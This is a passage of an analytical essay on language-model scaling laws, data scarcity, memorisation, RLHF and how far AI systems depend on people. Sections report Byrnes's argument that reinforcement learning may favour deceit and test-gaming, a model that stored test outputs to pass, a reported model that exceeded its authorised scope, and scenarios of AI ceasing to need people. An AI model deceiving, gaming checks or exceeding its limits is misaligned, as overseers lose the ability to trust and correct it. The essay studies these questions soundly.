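Hoffmann and colleagues tested this reasoning by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training an earlier model, Gopher, had taken about the same amount of computation, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tasks, although it was a quarter of the size.

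The formula predicts only average error over ordinary text. A model's loss could fall by 0.05 because the model became slightly better at everything or because it learned to do something it couldn't do before. A forecaster can use the formula to judge whether too few parameters or too little text is limiting a model, but not to predict which abilities the model will gain.

### What later work corrected

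The 2022 paper's constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. For the first model in the table, they give almost the same total loss (2.13) and floor (1.97) as the corrected constants. But the part of the loss due to a shortage of text comes out at 0.28, nearly twice the corrected figure, which exaggerates how much more text would help.

This made the formula inconsistent with the rest of the paper. It implied that the best use of a fixed amount of computation was to train on about 70 tokens per parameter, but Hoffmann and colleagues had trained Chinchilla on 20, in line with their other two methods. Besiroglu and colleagues traced the discrepancy to fitting software that stopped too early and to rounding in the published constants. The corrected formula also gives about 20.

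That ratio has held up well. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that the 2022 paper's parameter counts were ambiguous by as much as 15.2%, but that the ratio stayed near 20 under every interpretation. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) refitted the same data and found that parameters and text should grow at almost equal rates as computation increases.

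The constants are much less certain. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports two estimates of the constant A for models trained on Wikipedia, 4.26 million and 239, based on different choices of training runs. The fitting method also matters. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a widely used shortcut overestimates the best number of training tokens for Meta's Llama 3 by about 60%. This mistake would waste only about 6.5% of the training computation, because the loss changes little near the best ratio of tokens to parameters.

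Twenty tokens per parameter is also the best ratio only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers often train a small model on far more text than this because a small model is cheaper to run. One version of Llama 3 has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or 1,875 tokens per parameter. By the corrected formula, a shortage of parameters adds 0.17 to the loss of a model like this, and a shortage of text adds 0.03. The number of parameters is the main limit here, but the developer chose that number to save money and could raise it at any time, whereas nobody can choose the size of a brain.

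### From memorising to general rules

A model with few parameters, trained on a great deal of text, can't store the text word for word. To predict it well, the model has to find patterns that hold across many passages. For instance, it can't memorise the answer to every addition problem, but a procedure for adding takes little space and also works on sums the model has never seen.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much information a model can store. They trained small models on random strings of tokens. Random strings contain no patterns, so a model could improve only by memorising them, and the researchers knew exactly how much information each dataset contained. The models memorised small datasets completely. With larger datasets, each model reached a maximum of about 3.6 bits per parameter, however much data the researchers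 added.

Mistral Large 4, a model from October 2026, has 1.05 trillion parameters. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store 3.78 trillion bits, or about 0.47 terabytes. This figure is rough because the models in the experiment had between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, and Mistral Large 4 is more than 50,000 times as large as the largest of them. However, Morris and colleagues also used their measurements to predict how easily someone could tell whether a passage had been in a model's training data, and these predictions were accurate for models with up to 1.5 billion parameters.

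Other experiments have found lower rates. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of about 2 bits per parameter for factual knowledge, which would give Mistral Large 4 a capacity of about 0.26 terabytes. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 bits in a different set-up, which would give about 0.1 terabytes. The rate evidently depends on what the model has to store and how researchers train it. It depends less on how many bits the computer uses for each parameter. When Morris and colleagues doubled that number from 16 to 32, capacity rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

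Even the highest of these estimates is small compared with a modern training set. A token takes up about 4 bytes of plain text, so the 15 trillion tokens behind Llama 3 come to about 60 terabytes. Most of this text is predictable from the words around it. Under the corrected scaling law, a perfect predictor would still have a loss of 1.8172, or about 2.6 bits per token, which amounts to 4.9 terabytes of unpredictable detail in the whole set. Mistral Large 4 could hold less than a tenth of that detail, but by the same calculation it could hold nearly all the unpredictable detail in about 1.4 trillion tokens, the size of Chinchilla's entire training set. The pressure to compress therefore comes from the ratio of text to parameters, and enlarging a model without adding text would weaken that pressure.

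When Morris and colleagues replaced the random strings with real text, the models first memorised individual passages. Once the text exceeded their capacity, they memorised less of each passage and became better at predicting new text. The models did worst on new text when the dataset was about as large as their capacity, and improved quickly as it grew larger. One possible explanation, which Morris and colleagues mention, is that a model without room for each passage has to use the same parameters for many of them, and so stores what they have in common.

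A lack of space is one way to produce general rules, but developers can also encourage them in a model with plenty of room to memorise. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the largest had enough capacity to memorise its training text several times over. With standard training it memorised too much, and it predicted new text worse than a model less than half its size. Kim and colleagues then strengthened weight decay, which shrinks parameters towards zero unless larger values help enough in fitting the data. With up to about 30 times the usual amount, larger models again predicted new text better than smaller ones.

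This weakens the argument that models with looser limits will memorise without limit. A future model may have enough parameters to store everything it reads and still learn rules, because its developers want it to cope with new cases. Those rules need not be the ones people use, since they only have to predict the training data compactly. The GPT-4 counting error described earlier came from a pattern that did this. Some arguments about deceptive AI also require models to prefer simple goals, and a preference for storing text compactly doesn't establish that.

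### Looking things up

The limit on how many facts a model can store in its parameters matters less when the model can also use facts stored elsewhere. It can read documents in its context window (the text it can take in at one time), search a collection of documents (retrieval), or write notes to a file and read them later. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters and 100 passes over the data to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a public database whose facts fit on an ordinary hard disk.

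Retrieval can also make up for some missing training data. Hoffmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which letting a model look up text had roughly the same effect as training it on ten times as many tokens. Under the corrected scaling law, ten times as much text cuts the data term by a factor of 2.3.

Outside storage does much less to improve a model's ability to use what it finds. A model with a medical textbook in its context can look up the dose of a drug. But it needs an understanding of medicine to recognise from a patient's vague description which drug to look up, and most of that understanding must already be in its parameters. A model can also fail to search because it can't tell from the question that it lacks a relevant fact.

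Context windows are also small compared with training sets. A window of a million tokens holds about 4 megabytes of plain text, and the model has to process that text again for each new task, or at least store and reload the results. Notes saved in files survive from one task to the next, but they don't change the parameters, so they let a system remember what has happened without necessarily making it more skilled. A model that has written itself instructions for an unfamiliar job has to read and follow them every time, whereas a person who does the job for a month no longer needs them.

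### When human text runs out

Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 12 trillion words, which is more than 1,300 times as many as a person would hear in a million hours of speech. People also learn from experience other than words, and a child who drops a cup learns something about cups that no transcript would contain. But models learn from far more language than people do, and so far developers have been able to get more of it whenever they needed it.

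*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that there are about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text written by people, and that models would use all of it between 2026 and 2032, with a median estimate of 2028. The paper multiplied the number of pages in Google's index by the average amount of text on a page, which gave about 510 trillion tokens. It then assumed that 10% to 40% of this was good enough for training, and that developers could increase its value three to five times by training on it repeatedly.

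The date follows from how fast training sets were growing. The largest contained around 10 trillion tokens in 2024, and sizes had been growing by a factor of 2.4 each year. If the trend continued, the largest sets would reach about 58 trillion tokens in 2026, 138 trillion in 2027 and 332 trillion in 2028. Errors in the estimated stock would not change the date much, because a stock half as large would run out only about ten months sooner.

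The forecast period had begun by October 2026, but on this trend the largest training sets would contain only about a fifth of the estimated stock. Leading developers rarely publish the size of their training sets, so outsiders can't easily check the trend. Researchers already treat the shortage as a practical problem. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, July 2026) describes the field as increasingly entering a period in which computation grows faster than the supply of good text. Kim and colleagues estimate that web text grows by 3% a year, while computation for training grows fourfold a year. Over five years at those rates, text would grow by 16% and computation about a thousandfold.

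Running out of new text would not stop progress. If the corrected scaling law held at 300 trillion tokens, far beyond the range of the experiments behind it, the data term would be only about 0.01. Even a much larger supply of similar text would then hardly improve average prediction. Developers would still lack data on subjects that people seldom write about, such as the many small steps of an experienced engineer's working day.

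The estimate also leaves out private text, such as emails and company records, and other kinds of data. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the web's images are equivalent to about 300 trillion text tokens and its video to about 1,350 trillion. They expected developers to turn to such sources, to text written by models, and to methods that let models learn more from the same data.

### Repeated and model-written text

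The simplest response to a shortage of data is to train on the same text several times. The original scaling law cannot describe this because it does not distinguish a new token from a repeated one, as *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out. Bryant's *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) adds that the law cannot represent overfitting, in which a model learns accidental details of its training data and becomes worse on new text.

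Qin and colleagues changed the data term to allow for text that developers derive from an existing collection:

L = E + A/N^a + B/(D + ηD′)^b

D is now the number of fresh tokens, and D′ is the number of derived tokens, whether repeated or paraphrased. The factor η (eta) is the value of a derived token relative to a fresh one, normally between 0 and 1. Qin and colleagues estimated η by training models with 14 million to 600 million parameters. The first repetitions were worth almost as much as new text, but the benefit soon levelled off, and it levelled off earlier for larger models and larger datasets.

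Their fitted formula limits how much repetition can add. For a model with 600 million parameters and 20 fresh tokens per parameter, endless repetition is worth as much as adding fresh text equal to about four times the original collection. For a model with 70 billion parameters and the same ratio, it is worth only about 0.6 times the original collection. This second figure is very uncertain, because that model would be more than a hundred times larger than any they trained. If it is roughly right, the estimate of 300 trillion usable tokens is too high, because it assumes that repetition multiplies the value of text by at least three. Correcting the estimate would make the projected date when usable text runs out roughly a year earlier.

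Qin and colleagues also had a language model write up to 16 paraphrases of each document. For the smallest models, training on paraphrases helped more than repeating the text. Above about 190 million parameters, paraphrases helped less when there were 20 fresh tokens per parameter, and the fitted formula implies that they would do little for models with 7 billion parameters or more. The paraphrasing model had 1.7 billion parameters, more than any of the models trained on its paraphrases. It may have passed on some of what it had learned from other text, and larger models would gain less from that.

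Other experiments have been more encouraging. Qin and colleagues cite one in which training on rephrased web pages was about three times as fast, and another in which a mixture with about 30% rephrased text was five to ten times as fast. But faster training mainly helps developers who are short of computation. It doesn't show how good the model will be once it has learned all it can, which is what developers who are short of data need to know. Paraphrases also add few facts to the original text.

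When nobody checks model-written text, it also passes one model's mistakes to the next, which learns them as facts. Information that the first model seldom mentions becomes rarer still. Developers can limit both problems by discarding bad text and keeping the original human text in the training mixture, but they need some way to recognise which text is bad.

### Simulated tasks

Simulated tasks avoid the problem if the simulation can check whether an attempt succeeded. Griffiths's example is AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the best human Go players after many human lifetimes of simulated play. The rules of Go settle who has won, so its developers could generate as much reliable training data as they could pay for. Mathematics and programming offer similar tasks, since a computer can check a formal proof or run code. Developers can therefore use computation to produce data in these fields,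 and copies of a model can practise in parallel and pool the results. Genewein and colleagues think that the shortage of high-quality data may be overcome "relatively smoothly" by training on data that systems generate through their own actions, in simulations and in the real world.

This seems likely for skills with a reliable test that is easy to run, and much less likely elsewhere. A simulation can teach only what its designers have built into it. That is enough for Go, where all the rules are known, but no one knows all the rules that govern a living cell, and a model that practised on a simplified cell would learn the simplifications too. An imperfect test causes a similar problem. If a program passes whenever it gives the right output on ten test cases, a model can succeed by writing a program that stores the ten outputs, and more practice will only make it better at this.

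An AI system can learn new facts by acting in the real world, but it then faces limits that simulation avoids. A model that learns to treat a disease by trying treatments has to wait for patients to recover, and one that learns to negotiate needs other parties willing to negotiate. However much computation the system has, other people and physical processes largely determine how fast it gains this kind of experience.

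### Learning from as little as a child

Children learn a language from a tiny fraction of the words used to train language models. In the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, researchers train language models on no more than 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear by early adolescence. Llama 3's training set is about 120,000 times as large. The winning approach in 2024 trained a model both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones. Entries that used more computation also tended to do better, even though all had the same word limit.

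Kim and colleagues used a similar amount of text, 200 million tokens or about 160 million words, and as much computation as would help. With the standard method, ten times as many parameters reduced the loss by less than 0.1. Stronger weight decay helped, and so did training several models separately on the same text and averaging their predictions. Averaging three models with 300 million parameters each did better than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. By extrapolating to unlimited parameters and an unlimited number of models, Kim and colleagues estimated that their best method would match the standard one with 5.17 times less data.

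The improvement doesn't have to make the finished system expensive to run. A single small model trained to imitate the combined predictions of eight models kept 83% of the benefit. In another test, on mathematical text, the method did better with 4 billion tokens than ordinary training did with 73 billion.

These results show that computation can replace some data, but they don't show that models are close to learning like children. A fivefold saving is small beside the gap between a child's experience and a modern training set. But that gap exaggerates the difference in efficiency, because Llama 3 learned many subjects that no child knows, in several languages. A fair comparison would give a child and a model the same experience and test them on the same abilities. No experiment with text alone can do that, because a child also sees, touches and asks questions.

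The methods that reduce the amount of data a model needs also have little in common with how children learn. One method, for example, trains several models on the same data and averages their predictions, whereas a child learns with a single brain. If developers keep closing the gap with such methods, they may produce systems that learn from little data without acquiring a child's inductive biases.

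### Where data will stay scarce

Some data will remain scarce however much text and computation developers have. Cosmologists have only one universe to observe, and particle physicists have to wait for rare events. A system knows almost nothing about a new user at first. In such cases, the system's conclusions depend heavily on its inductive bias.

Suppose a digital assistant wants to estimate how often a new user will decline invitations to meetings. From its experience with other people, it starts with a guess of 50% and gives this guess as much weight as ten observed invitations. Its estimate after each new observation is then

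(5 + number declined) / (10 + number received)

If the user declines the first three invitations, the assistant estimates that the user declines 8/13 of meetings, or about 62%. An assistant that used only the data would conclude that this user declines every meeting. After 300 invitations, 270 of them declined, the assistant with the initial bias estimates 89% and the one without it estimates 90%. The bias made a large difference after three observations and hardly any after 300.

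Human-like biases are most likely in cases such as this one, where the assistant is learning about a person. The most useful starting assumptions are those that hold for people in general, and the assistant can learn these from human text and from its earlier users. Griffiths adds that people expect others to learn about as fast as they do, so a system that works with them is under pressure to keep up.

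Cosmology is a less clear case. A system that has learned physics from human textbooks will probably share many of human physicists' assumptions, at least at first. But it could search through far more theories than any physicist has time to consider, and prefer one that people would find unnatural. Scarce data force any learner to rely on strong assumptions, but they do not determine which ones. So a shortage of data is good evidence that a system will think like a person only if it is learning about people or got most of its assumptions from them.

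## Dependence on people and their institutions

Today's language models got most of their assumptions from people, work among people, and depend on people for chips, electricity and permission to run. Any one of these ties could weaken while the others stay the same.

### Learning from human text and ratings

A model learns about people because it has to predict what they write. Suppose its training text contains an email in which an employee asks for a third extension to a deadline, followed by the manager's reply. A model that has learned only grammar will spread its predictions over many possible replies. If it has also learned how managers react to a third request, it will give a higher probability to the actual reply, so its loss will be lower. It learns about apologies, contracts, jokes and threats in the same way, without anyone labeling any of this as social knowledge.

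Developers then hire people to rate the model's answers, and adjust its parameters so that it gives highly rated answers more often. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, put the number of raters in the tens of thousands. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If a reply y had probability p₀(y) before this stage and the ratings give it a score of r(y), the best compromise between score and penalty is a new probability

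p(y) ∝ p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

where β is the weight of the penalty and ∝ means "proportional to".

Suppose the original model gives a polite reply 60% of the time and a rude one 40% of the time, and raters score the polite reply one point higher. If β is 0.5, training multiplies the odds of a polite reply by e², or about 7.4, which makes the model polite 92% of the time. But if the original model had only a one-in-a-million chance of giving some reply, the same one-point advantage over all other replies would raise that chance to about seven in a million. Training of this strength mostly selects among things that people already write. If β is 0.05, the factor becomes e²⁰, or about 485 million, and the one-in-a-million reply becomes almost certain. How closely a model still follows the human text it learned from therefore depends on how strongly its developers train it afterward.

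### Models as social technologies

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues conclude from this origin that it is a mistake to think of large models as intelligent agents. They compare the models with two older kinds of invention, cultural technologies and social technologies. In a separate note, their coauthor Shalizi (2025) defines cultural technologies, such as writing and print, as those that change how ideas pass from one mind to another. Social technologies, such as markets and bureaucracies, compress what many people know into something simple enough to act on. A baker can respond to a rise in the price of flour without knowing about the drought that caused it. In the same way, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing, through the chatbot, with thousands of earlier applicants and the people who rated the model's answers. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment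 Institute, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) add that researchers with access to the model and its training text can trace an output to individual documents and their authors.

Researchers can test one consequence of this view. Training for good average performance sacrifices accuracy in rare situations for accuracy in common ones. A model's social knowledge should therefore be best for common situations and for groups that write a lot, and worst for small groups and for anything new. A model might accurately describe how office workers negotiate a pay rise but not how a village with few written records settles a dispute over grazing. Farrell and Shalizi warn that a model's output may not indicate when it is unreliable.

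Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues give a convincing account of where the models' knowledge comes from. Their claim that the models are not agents, and that more data and computation will not make them agents, is much less convincing. They define an agent as something that acts on a changing world, revises its picture of that world in light of evidence, and can form new goals. In March 2025 they wrote that all AI systems were still very far from this, though they accepted that an artificial system could do it in principle. But GPT-6 Astra, unlike a library catalogue, used over $200 worth of computation on proving a theorem in its work on the Erdős problems. A system made out of other people's knowledge can still pursue an objective step by step, so knowing that it is a social technology isn't enough to tell us how it will act.

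### What reinforcement learning might remove

Byrnes thinks language models generally behave well because of their human origin, and he expects later systems to lose this advantage. *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) argues that when a current language model carries out a skilful plan, it almost always produces each step because a person would have written something similar in the same situation. During pretraining, the initial stage of learning to predict text, seeing which word comes next directly makes the model more likely to write that word. People, by contrast, imitate others only when they want to. A teenager may take up skateboarding after seeing someone he admires do it, but probably not after seeing someone he despises do it.

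A system that learned only from rewards would lack this direct route from observation to behaviour. Byrnes gives the example of someone with no social instincts who sees a man called Ahmed queuing for ice cream. They would learn how to get ice cream and what Ahmed wants, but would feel no urge to fit in or sympathise with him. Byrnes thinks a reward-driven AI system would also lack these feelings, and would treat people as one more complicated mechanism to exploit. It could understand human feelings very well without caring about them.

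He sets out the effect on language models in three steps:

1. After pretraining, most of a model's friendly behaviour is sincere, in the sense that it stays friendly when circumstances change, because friendliness in human text is usually like that. The model also produces a lot of grumpy or incoherent text.
2. Training on human ratings removes most of the grumpy and incoherent text. It can't distinguish friendliness that will last from friendliness that would end as soon as betrayal paid, since the two look the same to a rater, so their proportions don't change.
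3. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers rewards success however the model achieves it. Byrnes expects this to favour deceit over sincere friendliness.

It is hard to say how far the third step has gone. Byrnes relies partly on reports from heavy users that reasoning models lie and cheat more than their predecessors. He also mentions that some early training tasks had bugs that let models succeed by cheating, and developers can fix bugs. He doesn't know whether they could ever make models more competent this way without making them less sincere.

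Byrnes illustrates how much pretraining contributes with figures he admits are guesses. A model with random parameters might have one chance in 10⁵⁰ of producing a difficult proof. After pretraining the chance might be 0.1%, after training on ratings 1%, and after reinforcement learning on checkable problems 30%. Pretraining multiplies the chance by 10⁴⁷, and everything afterwards by only 300. Counted in factors of ten, pretraining accounts for about 95% of the increase, a little less than the 99% that Byrnes gives elsewhere. But this percentage is a poor guide to how much of a model's character will survive later training. A factor of 300 is far more than the factor of 7.4 that made the model in the earlier example reliably polite, and it could make a model reliably rude just as easily. Human text contains plenty of dishonesty, so later training has to change very little to bring it out.

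The same reasoning suggests that a model's social knowledge will outlast its friendly dispositions. A model that does business with people gets more reward if it understands them, so reinforcement learning is unlikely to remove that understanding and may improve it. Whether the model stays honest depends on whether its tasks reward honesty. Developers can include human judgements in the reward, and check how the model reached a result as well as whether the result is correct. Byrnes's more drastic prediction concerns a future "brain-like" AI that would learn without imitating text. Its developers would have to write a reward function that made kindness rewarding in itself, which he says nobody yet knows how to do. This is a serious problem if such systems are built, but the prediction applies to today's language models only to the extent that their training comes to resemble that of brain-like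 AI.

### Is ability in the mind or in civilisation?

François Chollet, who created the neural network library Keras, argued in a 2017 essay that a mind's surroundings limit how capable it can become. Yudkowsky quoted the essay at length in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017). Chollet was disputing the idea that an AI slightly better than people at designing AI would design a better one, which would design a better one still, until the result was far more capable than people. He thought intelligence is always adapted to a particular body, environment and upbringing. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and children who grow up without human company don't learn to speak or think as others do. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have spoken a language with fewer than 5,000 words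 and never learned to read.

Chollet concluded that most human ability lies outside individual brains, in books, tools, mathematics and institutions. If so, improving one brain will not help much. People with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world, and he saw no reason why an AI with a superhuman brain would. He argued that civilisation builds AI and would go on improving it at roughly the usual pace.

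Yudkowsky replied that AI systems can draw on the same civilisation. The first AlphaGo first learned from stored human games, so it didn't need human masters to play against. Less than two years later, its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned the game from scratch in three days and played far better than any person. He asked why the same could not happen with reasoning or scientific method, since humanity taught itself both without outside help. He also argued that the exceptional people's brains barely differed from anyone else's, so their modest success shows little about what a far larger or faster system could do, just as the smartest chimpanzees' inability to build rockets shows little about what humans can do.

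Yudkowsky also pointed out that an AI might need some experience without needing a lot. It might have to learn to control an octopus's body, for example, but that could take three days instead of thirty years. Many people working together also don't necessarily think better than one exceptional person. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's best chess player, won a game against thousands of opponents who discussed their moves online and were led by four chess masters. Yudkowsky blamed their loss on the slowness of human communication, which might not hold back a group of AI systems in the same way.

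Chollet's premise is therefore largely right, but it does not support his conclusion. If human ability is stored in libraries and software, a system that can read the libraries and run the software has access to much of that ability. Yudkowsky's best example, Go, also has a weakness, because Go is easy to simulate, but much of what people know about running a factory or a hospital is not written down and cannot be simulated.

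Their disagreement comes down largely to how much of the work has to wait for the outside world. Yudkowsky guessed that AI researchers who could think a thousand times faster, with ordinary computers for their experiments, might make progress 50 times as fast. Amdahl's law, a standard formula in computing, shows what this assumes. If a share w of the work doesn't speed up and the rest becomes k times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

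S = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/k)

If the researchers work 1,000 times faster (k = 1,000), a 50-fold gain means that about 2% of the work has to wait (w). If 10% has to wait, the gain is about tenfold, and if half does, progress only doubles. Making the researchers a million times faster would hardly change these last two results.

### How fast institutions can change

The best-known argument that the share is large is *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades. The paper distinguishes four stages: inventing a method, such as the language model; building products with it; deciding to use those products; and making the changes to firms, habits and laws that widespread use requires. They argue that each stage has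 its own speed limit, and that better models directly speed up only the first.

Their main historical case is the electrification of factories. Electric power brought little gain in productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first generating station, because factory owners first had to redesign whole buildings and ways of working. AI shows a similar gap between how many people use it and how much they use it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

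The need for safety also slows the development and use of AI. Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool had done well in the company's own tests, but in use it missed two thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which happens only once someone suspects an infection. Mistakes like this are a good reason for hospitals to adopt AI slowly. Self-driving cars improve with practice, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did in a few hours, but they have taken more than two decades because nobody can let them crash millions of times to learn.

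In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor restated their position in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They wrote that many limits on AI's power "are (and should be) external" to the systems, so an AI could not remove them by improving its own design. They accept that the technology may advance quickly, so they would not count a powerful new model as evidence against their position. They point out that air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century technology, although the high cost of this is well known.

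The cases show that most organisations adopt new technology slowly. They are weaker evidence about the first adopters, which could gain a great deal of power before the rest catch up. AI developers, for example, can use a new model in their own research without persuading any hospital or factory owner to adopt it. The words "and should be" also combine a prediction with a recommendation. A drug trial will take time whatever anyone decides, but a legal requirement for human approval lasts only as long as people keep it in force.

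AI systems may also come to run parts of the institutions that now slow them down. Suppose a regulator takes two years to approve a medical device, with one year spent testing it in patients and one spent by people reading documents. An AI system that did the reading in a day would cut the total to about a year, but couldn't cut it much further. The institution would still set the pace, but the pace would depend less on how fast people work. Farrell and Shalizi regard how AI and bureaucracy will interact as an open question, and want researchers to find out where AI reinforces, reshapes or replaces the older institutions.

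Their surroundings are therefore likely to keep shaping what even very capable AI systems can do, but change could still be much faster than Chollet expected. The other participants in those surroundings also don't have to be human, since AI systems will increasingly deal with one another.

### What AI systems need from people now

At present, no AI system can do without people's help, though a future system could, even if it acted among people. People mine the materials for chips, make the chips, build data centres, maintain the power supply and replace parts that fail. Epoch AI estimates that a large data centre costs $38 billion, which has to come from investors who expect something in return. Bakshi borrows a distinction from law between participants in a system of rules and the instruments they use. AI systems are currently instruments, so a person or company has to sign contracts and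 pay bills for them.

They also need permission, as a recent case shows. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. According to a Reuters report, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI had a commercial interest in releasing its newest model, but whether to release it was still the company's decision, however capable the model was.

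The case is only limited evidence that AI systems depend on people. OpenAI shelved a release, which is different from deleting a model or refusing to run it internally. It could do so only because it had tested the model and noticed the problem, and a system that behaved well in tests and badly afterwards would have passed. The problem was that the model did not stay within limits people had set. A model can go beyond what people have authorised, at least until someone notices, but it cannot run without electricity, so permission is a weaker constraint than the supply of power.

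A system's dependence on people in general does not give any particular person much influence over it. A model needs someone to host it, but if several companies are willing, none of them can set conditions by refusing. An ordinary user has even less influence. Anyone who expects an AI system to treat people well because it needs them has to explain why it would also treat people well when it doesn't need their help.

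### Whether the need will last

Yudkowsky doubted that AI systems would always need people. He suggested that if an AI learned to design proteins that fold as it wished, it could build its own biological and molecular machinery, and would then have little use for most of what the human economy produces. This may be physically possible, but designing a protein is a very long way from replacing mines, chip factories and power stations, and each step would require experiments that take time.

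It is easier to imagine people gradually handing over one kind of work after another, because AI does it more cheaply, until the supply chain can run without them. If keeping a model running takes 100 kinds of work, all essential, and AI systems can do 99 of them, people could still shut the model down by refusing to do the last one. AI systems could therefore remain almost completely dependent on people while taking over nearly all the work, and then stop depending on them quite suddenly. If so, their dependence on people today is weak evidence about how long it will last.

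AI systems will probably depend on people longest for physical work. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 463*, describes ENPIRE, an NVIDIA project in which AI agents improved the control programs of robots in the real world. Adding more robots created infrastructure problems, so progress did not increase in proportion to their number. The project shows that AI systems have begun to do physical work too, and that robots are harder to scale up than software, but one early project can't establish how long such problems will last.

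Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in charge because badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be profitable. They predict that as AI takes over more tasks, a growing share of human jobs will consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it. Companies could restrict each system to the access it needs, monitor it and stop it automatically when it crosses a threshold. Waymo, a cautious self-driving company, has outlasted Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit, which had worse safety records.

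If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, AI systems could remain dependent on people's permission long after they stopped needing human labour. But competition weakens this dependence. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that if a person has to approve every action, the approval tends to become a formality, or a less careful competitor wins. People may also come to depend on the systems. Withholding a model that nobody uses yet, as OpenAI did, is much easier than withdrawing one that runs a city's hospitals. The hospital system's operators could still switch it off, but people could die as a result, so the threat would be less credible.

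Byrnes is divided on how a system would behave if it stopped depending on people. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) presents the arguments as a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist thinks that people are honest partly because they can imagine being caught, and that a sufficiently powerful AI could find lies that nobody would detect. The optimist replies that people also act out of pride, and may care how they would look to a fictional character who can neither reward nor punish them. The optimist's example is Lee Kuan Yew, who he thinks stayed fairly humble despite having a great deal of power in Singapore for 30 years. The pessimist answers that even this kind of pride needs occasional contact with people who might object.

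The dialogue concerns a hypothetical AI with human-like social drives, but it also explains why the three social ties need separate forecasts. All three hold today. A model's social origin is part of its history and cannot lapse, although harder training on rewards could remove its habits of treating people well while leaving its knowledge of them intact. Social surroundings will last as long as the systems have to act among others, whether people or other AI systems. Dependence on people is the tie most likely to lapse, and it could do so late and quickly. A system that no longer needed people would then treat them well only if its training had given it another reason to.

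## Groups of AI systems, copying and a single dominant system

An AI system that no longer needed people could still live among many copies of itself, because its operators can copy it along with its memory. If an instance spends a month learning how a hospital handles its bills and keeps notes on every exception, every copy that receives the notes starts with that month of experience. As Genewein and colleagues point out, operators can also halt an instance, restore it from a backup, or start more instances when there is more work. A hospital has to train each new human clerk because people can't transfer their experience directly, a limit that Griffiths uses to explain much of human culture.

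Instances can also pool what they learn after copying. If 1,000 instances each do a day's work and share the results, each has access to nearly three years of experience by evening. Instances with identical parameters could also each calculate how their own experience should change the parameters, then all apply the average change. Most of today's models keep the same parameters until developers train a new version, so their instances share experience by exchanging text.

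Genewein and colleagues add that watching someone else act can be a poor way to learn how to decide. A driver's log might show that she slowed down before a bend but leave out the road sign she saw, so a learner would copy the slowing without knowing what to look for. Copies of an AI system should have less of this problem, because each can pass on everything it observed as well as what it did.

Fast communication would change how large groups organise themselves. Suppose 10,000 employees each write a 500-word report every week. Reading all the reports aloud would take about 556 hours, so a human director relies on layers of managers to summarise them. Instances of an AI system could read all 10,000 at once. Genewein and colleagues infer that an AI chief executive could almost literally talk to every employee, and that its organisation would need fewer layers. It would probably still need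 some, because the reports come to about 6 million tokens, six times what fits into a million-token context window. Instances would therefore have to summarise for one another and would lose some detail.

### Institutions for people who can't be copied

Schools and apprenticeships exist largely because every person has to learn a skill from scratch. Professional exams exist because nobody can inspect a skill directly, and firms plan for succession because experts take their expertise with them when they leave. Identical copies of an AI system need much less training, testing and succession planning. One exam could certify a thousand copies if they also had the same tools and information.

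Contracts are a harder case. Gurney and Morstatter (2026) point out in *Beyond Named Mechanisms* that a human service contract combines a lasting identity, a skill, a duty to perform, liability and a right to payment. This combination makes sense for people because each worker is one person with a skill that is hard to reproduce. With software, a skill can be copied without its original holder's account, debts or contractual history.

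To show that copying leaves these questions open, Gurney and Morstatter simulated 16 route planners, an exact copy of each, and 8 customers with 64 jobs. They ran the same jobs under three sets of rules:

- Each copy is a new supplier, which owns its skill and receives the payment.
- The original owner licenses the skill, and temporary workers without accounts do the jobs and then disappear.
- Each copy is a successor, which shares the original's duties but doesn't inherit its balance.

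The technical work was identical in all three runs, including the routes and completion times. The number of economic participants was 40 under the first and third sets of rules and 24 under the second. Gurney and Morstatter don't claim that any of the three is more efficient. Every job succeeded, so the question of who pays when a copy fails never came up in the simulation, though settling that question is a large part of what contracts are for.

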